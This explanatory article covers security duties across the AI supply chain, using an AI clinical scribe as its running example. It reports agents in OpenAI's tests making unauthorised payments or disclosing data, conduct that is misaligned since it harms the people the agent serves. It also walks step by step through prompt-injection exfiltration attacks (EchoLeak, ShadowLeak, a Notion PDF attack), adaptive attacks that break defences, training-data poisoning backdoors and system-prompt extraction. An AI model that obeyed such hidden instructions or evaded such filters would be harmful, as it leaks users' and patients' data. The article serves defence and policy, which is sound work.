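# Information security duties for AI systems: what developers and deployers owe, and how they report breaches to each other

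## The companies in the chain and the kinds of duty they owe

Information security duties for AI systems require the companies that make, host and use AI to protect it against attack and to report when that protection fails. Security covers confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (only the right people can change it) and availability (it works when people need it). Companies owed such duties long before AI, but the duties are harder to assign for an AI product because it usually comes from several companies, and the one the public deals with seldom made the model inside.

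Together these companies form the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a company as upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work; the company that receives it is downstream. The paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to map links between about 9,700 organisations. It describes the result as a network more than a line, since a company can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. A line is usually accurate enough to describe the supply chain for a single product.

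### Example: an assistant that drafts a clinic's letters

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it, summarise the transcript as a letter and enter information in the patient's record.

Suppose a clinic buys its scribe from a small software company that has not trained its own language model. The company sends each transcript, with instructions on how the letter should look, to a model that a second company trained and a third company runs. The draft comes back through the software company, and the clinician corrects and signs it.

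The model developer holds the training data and the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. It can change how the model behaves by releasing a new version. If the scribe company calls the developer's own service, the developer may well see a patient's words. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default, and a customer needs its approval to opt out. These logs may contain prompts (the text that a customer sends to the model) and responses. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, does not see what happens to copies on other companies' computers and cannot repair them.

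The inference host is the company that runs the model for others. It holds a working copy of the weights and, at least while it handles a request, the prompt and the response. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that its own team operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developers cannot enter those accounts, so they have no access to the logs, prompts or responses. This is good for the patient's privacy, but it also means that the model developer cannot see for itself that someone is attacking its model on Bedrock. AWS or a customer would have to tell it.

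How long a host keeps the text depends on the host, the model and even the type of request. Fireworks AI is an inference host that suffered a breach in October and November 2026. Under its *Zero data retention* policy, it holds prompts and responses for open models only in volatile memory, usually for the length of the request, and logs metadata such as the amount of text. But if the scribe company uses its Responses API, Fireworks AI stores whole conversations for up to 30 days by default. Fireworks AI also lets customers adapt models with their own data, and its *Secure Training* separately covers what it retains from that work. A clinic has to ask its supplier which of these services and settings it uses, because the clinic cannot tell from the outside.

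The answer can also go out of date. In June 2026 AWS began requiring customers who wanted to use certain models to let it share their prompts and responses with the model's developer, as that month's version of AWS's *Data retention* shows. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that this broke the guarantee that had led regulated companies to choose Bedrock. AWS had ended the sharing by November. Under the current version of *Data retention*, AWS itself keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days for three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2). AWS staff may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. Customers must switch this on before they can use those models, which answers part of the complaint. In the example, however, the customer is the scribe company, so the clinic may never hear of the change.

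Companies disagree about whether they need to keep customers' prompts. Stored prompts help a company spot misuse, but they can also be stolen. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a way to detect patterns of misuse without retaining business customers' data, while Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most advanced models. OpenAI's version requires customers to set up storage under their own control, which they then have to secure.

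The scribe company is an application developer, which means it makes a product that runs on someone else's model. It holds the product's code, the standing instructions sent with every transcript, the clinics' accounts and the access keys that identify it to the host. Anyone who copies a key can send requests in the company's name. AWS leaves customers to protect their own account credentials, and recommends a second login factor and a log of user activity.

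The scribe company and its suppliers may also hold a lot of patient information. The *Subprocessors* page of Aduvera, which makes a scribe tool, lists Google's cloud as the host for patient names, transcripts, generated notes and temporary audio. DictaFlow, a medical dictation product, can send audio to one company for transcription and audio or text to OpenAI, while two other suppliers may store account and audit data. So one product may have several hosts, each holding different data. Lists like these are a better starting point for a clinic than the map by Cen and colleagues, which is densest around large model developers and leaves out private deals.

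Companies keep more than one kind of log. OpenAI records administrative events, such as changes to users and access keys, separately from the content of requests, and a zero-retention setting does not affect those records. After an intrusion, they could show that someone created a new key, but not what the intruder asked the model with it.

The clinic holds the patient records and staff logins, and it decides whether the scribe may read from the record or write to it. It sees the finished draft, but not the model's weights or the host's logs. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises clinics to check where recordings and transcripts are held at each stage and to give the supplier clear instructions on storage. The clinic can usually delete the recordings and transcripts once a clinician has approved the summary. The patient has the right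 to ask the clinician not to use the scribe, but controls very little else.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no company in such a chain has complete information. Developers know the limits and common failures of their models but not how customers will use them. The organisation at the end of the chain knows how it uses the product but may not know about these failures. Reed and colleagues suspect that commercial confidentiality is the main reason companies don't share this knowledge. They add that some risks come from the way the parts interact and appear only once the product is in use.

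### Who is a developer and who is a deployer

A developer is an organisation that makes an AI model or a product that runs on one. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work and under its own authority. In the example, the model company and the scribe company are developers, and the clinic is the deployer.

Laws and codes use other names for these companies. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer (European Commission, *Article 3* page). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and hardware products, uses "manufacturer" (official text on EUR-Lex). The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "Developer" and "System Operator". Data protection law instead distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's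 instructions.

| | Model developer | Scribe company | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Provider; also "downstream provider", because it builds a model into its product | Deployer |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer, if it markets the model as a software product | Manufacturer, if the scribe is a product under the Act | None |
| UK code | Developer | Developer; also System Operator, if it deploys the scribe for clients | System Operator |
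| EU and UK data protection law | No role in the clinic's data unless prompts reach it | Processor, or joint controller | Controller |

According to NHS England, the scribe company becomes a joint controller if it decides a significant part of why and how the data is processed. It could become one by using patients' recordings to improve its own product.

The inference host has no column because most of these schemes have no role designed for it. The UK code applies to cloud operators indirectly, by recommending that Developers and System Operators write contracts with them that support the code's requirements. Data protection law applies to the host directly, as another processor, when patient data pass through its machines.

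These terms also need careful reading in academic writing. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts the model and "user" for the party in the clinic's position.

One company can also hold several roles. OpenAI develops models and runs a chatbot on them. A hospital that builds a scribe from an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers is developer, host and deployer. Under the UK code's definitions, this hospital is both a Developer and a System Operator, although the code's table of examples lists an organisation that creates a system for in-house use as a Developer only. It is safer to follow the definitions, because the hospital has nobody else to carry out the operator's tasks. A clinic in the EU can become a provider under the AI Act if it commissions a scribe and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use.

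### Vulnerability, security incident and personal data breach

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has used it. A security incident is an event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. A personal data breach is a security incident in which someone loses, alters, discloses or gains access to personal data by accident or without authority. Many security incidents involve no personal data.

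Example: the scribe company's administration page has a fault that lets an outsider in without a password.

- A researcher finds the fault and reports it. Nobody else has used it. This is a vulnerability.
- An intruder uses the fault to rewrite the template for letters, and touches no patient's information. This is a security incident, because the intruder has damaged the integrity of the system.
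- The intruder goes on to open stored transcripts. This is a personal data breach.

AI systems can have ordinary faults like this one, but they can also have weaknesses specific to AI, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Evidence of the intruder's visit would meet that test, but the researcher's report would not. The Act's definition of an incident that affects a product's security also includes events that are only capable of weakening the product's protection, so a company cannot rule out an incident just because it has found no damage.

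The AI Act uses a different concept, the "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't have to involve an attacker. If a model mistakenly put the wrong dose in a letter and a patient came to serious harm as a result, that would qualify.

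### The kinds of duty

The duty to secure applies before anything has gone wrong. It obliges a company to prevent attacks where it can, and to limit the damage where it cannot. Under the UK code, for instance, a Developer that offers its model through an interface must apply controls against attacks through it, such as limits on the rate of requests. ("Must" here means a requirement of a code that organisations choose to follow.)

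The duty to tell another company exists because of the gaps in knowledge that Reed and colleagues describe. If a Developer identifies a threat that it cannot resolve, the UK code requires it to tell System Operators, who must tell the people using the system. Developers must also notify System Operators of security updates. A vulnerability alone can trigger the duty to tell another company. A clinic that learns of the faulty administration page before any transcript has leaked can stop using the scribe until the company fixes the page.

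The duty to tell an authority or the people affected normally starts later, when there is evidence of an attack or harm. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, distinguishes in *Personal data breaches* between breaches that an organisation must report to the authority within 72 hours and breaches that it must also communicate to individuals. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) describes a newer duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities.

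A company can meet one of these duties and fail another. A host that fixes a vulnerability within an hour has done its security work, but if it tells nobody about the breach, the clinic downstream cannot warn its patients.

The duties come from five sources:

- Product security law, chiefly the Cyber Resilience Act, makes manufacturers answer for the products they sell, with reporting duties from 11 September 2026 and most others from 11 December 2027, the dates in Bootlin's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*.
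- Data protection law, in the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies wherever personal data are at stake, whatever the technology.
- AI law, above all the EU's AI Act, adds duties for particular kinds of AI, including cybersecurity requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk.
- Contract carries duties from one company to the next, as when the scribe maker Heidi told the American Psychiatric Association that it had agreements under US health privacy law with all its subprocessors, the suppliers that handle data on its behalf.
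- Civil liability lets people who suffer harm claim compensation, and NHS England warns that a care provider may have to pay even where the supplier was at fault, because it cannot delegate its duty of care to the patient.

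## How AI systems can be attacked in ways ordinary software cannot

The faulty administration page in the clinic example is an ordinary software flaw. A programmer can find the code that lets the outsider in, correct it, and check that the page requires a password. The weaknesses specific to AI come from the language model. It learns its behaviour from data, so no programmer wrote the rules it follows. It also receives instructions and information mixed together in one text.

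### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The name resembles that of SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old.

Suppose a clinic's website has a box where staff search for a patient by surname. A program adds whatever they type to a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. If it adds the text directly, someone can type a further command instead of a surname, and the database will run it. To prevent this, the program can use a parameterised query, in which it sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever was typed as a name to look up.

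A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In the clinic's scribe, the company's standing instructions, the clinician's request and the transcript all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model predicts the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that security staff who know SQL injection often misunderstand prompt injection for this reason. Developers can label some of the text as data, or train the model to give priority to instructions. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

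The attacker need not have access to the AI system. An attack on the clinic could go like this:

1. The attacker sends the clinic a referral letter that contains text a person will not notice, such as white letters on a white page.
2. Staff file the letter in the patient's record.
3. Weeks later, a clinician asks the scribe to draft a letter, and the scribe fetches the referral as background.
4. The model reads the hidden text along with everything else and acts on it, for example by leaving an allergy out of the draft.

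This is indirect prompt injection, and the victim is normally the user. In a direct injection, the person using the system types the instructions. Both differ from a jailbreak, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules, usually to obtain harmful content.

### EchoLeak: an attack by email

The best-documented case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that a stranger could send an employee one email and receive confidential information back, without the employee clicking on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack in four steps:

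1. **Getting the instructions in.** Microsoft had a classifier, a separate program that looked for injected instructions. The researchers worded the email as a normal business request to its human reader, and the classifier missed it.
2. **Getting the data into the answer.** When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the hidden instructions led it to put confidential details inside a web address. Microsoft's filter removed links to outside sites, but it did not recognise one alternative way of writing them.
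3. **Removing the need for a click.** The researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image. The employee's software tries to load images automatically, and the request to load this one carries the data with it.
4. **Getting past the browser.** A security rule blocked images from sites that Microsoft had not approved. A Microsoft Teams service was on the approved list, however, and would fetch outside addresses on request, so the researchers sent the data through that.

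The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The email also contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer did not reveal the source of the problem.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. EchoLeak therefore shows that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but not how often attackers try it. Assessments of its severity also disagreed. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

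The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions led the system to find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's address. The researchers report that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request to the attacker came from the AI service's servers, not from the user's computer, so the customer's logs might contain no trace of it. A deployer in that position could suffer a personal data breach and have no way of finding out unless the developer told it.

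### Misuse of an agent's permissions

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending email or running code. It works with permissions that a user or employer has given it. An attacker who can steer the agent can use those permissions without stealing a password.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker can get it to use authority that the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in conventional software, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises organisations whose agent reads text from outsiders to consider what an outsider could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

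An attacker may need little more than a PDF to steal a company's data through an AI agent. Notion, whose software stores companies' documents and databases, released its agents in September 2025. A day later, Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* reported an attack demonstrated by Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity. The attack used a PDF that looked like a report on customer feedback but contained hidden white text. As The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes, a user only had to upload the file and ask for a summary. The agent then read the company's client list, put names and revenue figures into a web address, and opened that address with its web search tool, which sent the list to the attacker's server. The agent was running on Claude Sonnet 4, then a leading model.

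The agent had permission to take each action. It could read the client list because the user could, and it could open web pages because Notion had given it a tool to do so. Notion itself lists the abilities that raise the risk: reading third-party content, reaching private information and connecting to outside sources. Willison calls attacks on this combination "lethal trifecta" attacks. Removing any one of the three abilities would stop such an attack, but Schneier (2025) observes in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* that these abilities are basically the point of an agent.

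In response, Notion improved its detection of injected instructions, including those in attachments, and limited what an agent could do after reading them. Users now have to approve suspicious links before an agent opens them, and administrators can switch off agents' web access. These limits are more dependable than detection because ordinary software enforces them, so they work even when the model has taken in the attacker's instructions. However, a user in a hurry may still approve a bad link.

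The NCSC article similarly recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to those that person would have. After reading a referral letter from outside the clinic, an AI scribe could still draft a reply for the clinician to check, but it could not send email or change the record. This restriction will remove much of the functionality some clinics paid for.

An agent can also cause a security incident when nobody is attacking it, by misusing its permissions or, for example, sending a patient's letter to the wrong address. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a disclosure of data, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models when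 to stop and ask for approval reduced these rates to 3.0% and 8.0%. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates in everyday work are probably lower.

### How well defences against injection work

Developers have published many defences against prompt injection, often with near-perfect test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against injection and jailbreaks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

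The difference was in the testing. Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence, see what fails and try something else. Nasr and colleagues imitated this with automated methods that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences.

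| Type of defence | How it works | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the untrusted text, or repeats the user's request after it | Over 95% of attacks succeeded against two defences; old attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time |
| Training | Trains the model further on examples of attacks | 96% succeeded against a defence with a reported rate of 2% |
| Filtering | A second model screens what goes in or comes out | Over 90% succeeded against three filters and 71% against a fourth |
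| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that injected text should disturb | 76% succeeded against one defence, and 95% once the attacker knew its design |

These results apply to determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power, and their automated attacks on the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often cannot. They also tested different defences in different ways, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. They still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But a buyer should not give much weight to a supplier's claim of near-zero risk without knowing whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product.

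Models themselves have since become much harder to attack. The table below draws on OpenAI's system card and on coverage of Anthropic's system cards by VentureBeat, ThreatCluster (*Claude Opus 5 Achieves 2% Success Rate Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*) and The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). The Decoder's article provides an older baseline. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

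| Model | Test | Chance that an attack succeeds | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% within 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 5.5% within 15 attempts | ThreatCluster |
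| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2% within 15 attempts | ThreatCluster |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | 27.0% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |

The number of attempts matters a great deal, because an attacker can send another email with almost no effort. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Claude Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because some of the test scenarios were much easier to break than others. A deployer therefore can't infer much from the average about its own product, which may be one of the easy ones.

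The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but attackers who kept trying got through its graphical interface more than half the time. A contract should therefore not use a rate measured in one setting to describe another.

Developers can also choose between measures that give very different impressions. In its own automated tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts on average, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. That is a failure rate of 0.21%, compared with 8.5% for the same model in the table. The two figures come from different attacks, and the first is an average over single attempts while the second allows 15. Neither figure gives the probability of a breach in use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point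 about the earlier model's results, which come from attacks in test environments.

### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

Data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, which takes place while a system is in use. An attacker plants material in the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves in the way the attacker wants. One version creates a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

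Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models impractical to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input.

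The success of the poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed. This matters to companies like the scribe maker, which may have no influence over how the model company collects text from the web but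 chooses its own fine-tuning examples and can control who adds to them.

The study leaves the practical danger uncertain. Its pretraining attacks produced only simple effects (gibberish or a switch from English to German), and developers now sell models far larger than the 13 billion parameters of the largest model tested. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that developers do before release. Further training on clean text did weaken one backdoor, though slowly and unevenly. The study's best-supported finding is a narrow one, that the size of the training data does not protect a model.

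### Extraction of training data and prompts

A model can memorise passages from its training data, especially passages that occur many times. An attacker may be able to recover some of them by giving the model the beginning of a document and asking it to continue, or by collecting many answers and looking for text that seems copied. If the scribe company fine-tuned its model on real letters, one patient's details could turn up in a draft for a different clinic. In a related attack, called membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone could be sensitive if every record came from, say, an HIV clinic.

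Removing a memorised letter from a trained model is difficult because, unlike a row in a database, it has no single location in the model's weights. Researchers have proposed "unlearning" methods that adjust the weights to suppress such information, but Nasr and colleagues include these among the defences that later work has repeatedly broken. The surest protection is to keep the data out of the training set.

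Attackers can also extract a product's standing instructions. The model receives these in the same stream of text as the user's request, so a user can try to make the model repeat them. In November 2026, a jailbreaker called Pliny published the instructions and tool definitions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the day Claude Fable 5.2 came out. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), the file contained 953,659 characters and covered 128 tools. Anthropic had published a version of 31,881 characters.

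Such a leak may not expose anybody's personal data, but attackers can learn from it which tools a system has and what rules it is supposed to follow. This helps them, as the last row of the table of defences shows. A company should therefore write its standing instructions assuming that outsiders will read them, and keep passwords and access keys elsewhere.

### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are files, and a thief can copy them like any other file, by breaking into a server or bribing an employee. But the developer cannot cancel stolen weights as it could a stolen access key. The thief has the model for good and can run it where the developer has no logs and cannot limit its use.

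Someone who steals a model's weights may also get a less restricted model than the public one. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved organisations can use, but with extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. If a developer applies such restrictions through separate filters, a copy of the weights does not include them. The thief can also study the model's internals to design attacks on copies that other companies still use, though Nasr and colleagues found such methods unreliable for language models.

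OpenAI has responded to the risk by encrypting checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of its Astra models and tightening access to them. But an inference host also has a working copy, so a developer that secures only its own servers does not protect every copy.

An attacker can also copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the attacker sends the model many requests and trains another model on the answers. Each request may look like normal use by a paying customer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that prompts to Claude Fable 5 pass through classifiers that check for distillation, among other things.

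### Why patching a model differs from patching code

Rules about vulnerabilities developed around ordinary software, where a supplier learns of a flaw, corrects the code and sends out an update. Flaws in an AI model differ in four ways that affect what the law can sensibly require.

**There may be no faulty line of code to correct.** EchoLeak relied partly on the link filter, the automatic loading of images and the Teams service, which were all ordinary software that Microsoft could change. Closing any one of those routes would have interrupted the attack. But in the first step, Copilot acted on a stranger's email because of how language models read text. A supplier can truthfully report that it has blocked a particular attack while the weakness behind it remains, so anyone who receives such a report should ask whether the weakness itself has been fixed.

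**A fix may reduce successful attacks without stopping them all.** Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, which is a real improvement but does not fix the flaw. A duty to "remedy" a vulnerability works well for the clinic's administration page. For prompt injection, a workable duty has to refer to something a company can show, such as how it tested, what rate it found and how it limited the harm from attacks that still succeed. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. That decision falls largely to the deployer.

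**Retraining can bring a flaw back.** A programmer can correct one line of code and leave the rest unchanged, but further training adjusts weights that affect many behaviours at once, so improving one behaviour can undo an earlier improvement in another. OpenAI checks for this by testing new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. New models also don't always improve on every measure. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark but scored between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use. A security test is therefore evidence about one version of a model, and a company that fine-tunes the model or accepts a new version needs to test again.

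**A flaw in a shared model reaches every deployer at once.** Many companies build on the same few models. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by the middle of 2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, and a single attack method could have worked on any of them with the same setup. But one change on Microsoft's servers protected them all. A central fix like this works only while the developer controls the running copy. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, every host and hospital that downloaded it has to replace its own copy.

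### Ordinary failures at AI companies

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described above. Aim Security and CodeIntegrity were demonstrating what was possible, and Souly and colleagues poisoned models they had trained themselves. Criminals often have simpler options, and neither of the following cases required any knowledge of how a language model works. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database containing chat histories and secret keys open to the internet with no password. Around the same time, Microsoft took legal action against a group it accused of using customers' exposed credentials to enter AI services and resell access to them.

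A handful of cases cannot establish what proportion of breaches begin this way. The comparison may also make AI systems look safer than they are, because an injection can leave little evidence. Even so, a company that neglects passwords, access keys and server configuration leaves the easiest ways in open to attackers.

Ordinary security also limits the damage from attacks that are specific to AI. Reddy and Gujral match each step of EchoLeak to established controls, such as giving a system only the access it needs and restricting where it can send data. These controls can stop the data from leaving, although they do not stop a model from acting on hidden text.

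The history of SQL injection is a reason to defend against the newer attacks before criminals use them more widely. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, yet by David C's account attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases that few had protected. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, but they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to prevent prompt injection.

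## Deciding which party should guard against which attack

Several companies can usually guard against the same attack. In the case of the referral letter with hidden text, the model developer could train its model to resist injected instructions, the scribe company could remove invisible text before the model reads a document, and the clinic could stop the scribe from reading letters from outside. Each precaution costs money and none works every time. Whoever writes the law, code or contract has to decide who must take which precaution and who pays if the attack succeeds anyway.

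### Four tests for placing a duty

Four questions help with these decisions:

- Who controls the weak point?
- Who knows about it, or could find out?
- Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?
- Who can pay for the loss?

For some attacks the answers agree. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights can bypass the safeguards that companies downstream have added. The clinic can't stop such a theft and would probably never hear of one, so the companies that hold copies of the weights should protect them.

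*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents that act on a person's online accounts, proposes a similar principle: responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The company that provides the agent would be responsible for privacy breaches the agent causes and for missing logs. The website the agent logs in to would be responsible for careless authentication. The account holder would be responsible for knowingly overriding a required warning. The word "knowingly" matters because a user can control whether to click through a warning without being able to judge it.

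Control and knowledge often belong to different companies. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that it only makes sense to hold a company accountable if it has both. Reed and colleagues find that neither the supplier nor the user of an AI agent has both. A duty to share information can partly fix this. Once the scribe company tells the clinic that hidden text in letters can change a draft, the clinic has both knowledge of the attack and control over which letters the scribe reads.

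A company's ability to pay matters to victims, and it also affects how much care the company takes, since a company with no money has little to lose from a claim. Even a large developer could struggle to pay if a flaw in a shared model brought claims from thousands of deployers in the same week. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond. However, ability to pay is a poor guide to who should take precautions, because a rich company can't guard a weak point it has no access to.

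### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists who study law argue that the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", should pay for that loss. It will then take the precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent. This works well when one party can do nearly everything to prevent the loss. For example, if a host leaves a database open to the internet, its customers cannot close it.

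The argument is weaker when both parties need to take care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law to explain that if several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that the rule protects from the loss will invest too little in preventing it.

Suppose a breach costs a deployer $2 million. The developer can take a precaution that costs $10,000 a year for each deployer, and the deployer can take a different one that costs $40,000 a year. The expected yearly loss is $2 million multiplied by the chance of a breach that year.

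| Precautions taken | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Developer's only | 4% | $80,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Deployer's only | 5% | $100,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| Both | 1% | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |

The best result is for both companies to act. But suppose each considers only its own costs and they make no deal.

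If the deployer bears the whole loss, the developer saves nothing by spending $10,000, so it takes no precaution. The deployer takes its own precaution because that lowers its costs, and therefore the total, from $200,000 to $140,000.

If the developer has to compensate the deployer in full, the developer takes its precaution and lowers its costs from $200,000 to $90,000. The deployer then has no reason to spend $40,000 on its own precaution. The total cost is $90,000, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider, but this is $20,000 a year more than if both had acted.

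Splitting the loss equally does not help either. Once the developer has acted, the deployer's precaution reduces the expected loss by $60,000. With an equal split, the deployer would gain only half of that, $30,000, from a precaution that costs it $40,000. For both to act, the developer's share of the loss has to be between 12.5% and about 33%. Few people drafting a contract would know the numbers well enough to find that range. In addition, a developer that could never pay more than $250,000 cannot bear more than 12.5% of the loss, whatever its contract says.

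A rule based on conduct is more forgiving. Suppose the developer pays for a breach only if it skipped its precaution, and the deployer bears the loss otherwise. The developer will spend $10,000 to avoid an expected bill of at least $100,000. The deployer then faces costs of $80,000 if it does nothing and $60,000 if it takes its own precaution, so it takes it. This rule requires someone to specify in advance which precautions each party should take, which is the main practical use of a security code.

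The result depends on the numbers, and some plausible changes would reverse it:

- The developer alone should act if the deployer's precaution costs more than $60,000, or if a breach costs less than about $1.33 million.
- The developer alone should also act if the two precautions mostly stop the same attacks, so that the chance of a breach with both is above 2%.
- The deployer alone should act if the developer's precaution costs more than $80,000 per deployer. A $10 million precaution costs $10,000 each for 1,000 deployers but $100,000 each for 100.

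The two companies could also make a deal. A deployer that bears the whole loss and already takes its own precaution would gain $80,000 a year if the developer took its precaution too, so it should be willing to pay the developer $10,000 to do so. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this kind of bargaining with a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing customers. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety, each customer negotiates a fee, and the customers then decide how much safety spending to add. Only the customers bear the cost of accidents.

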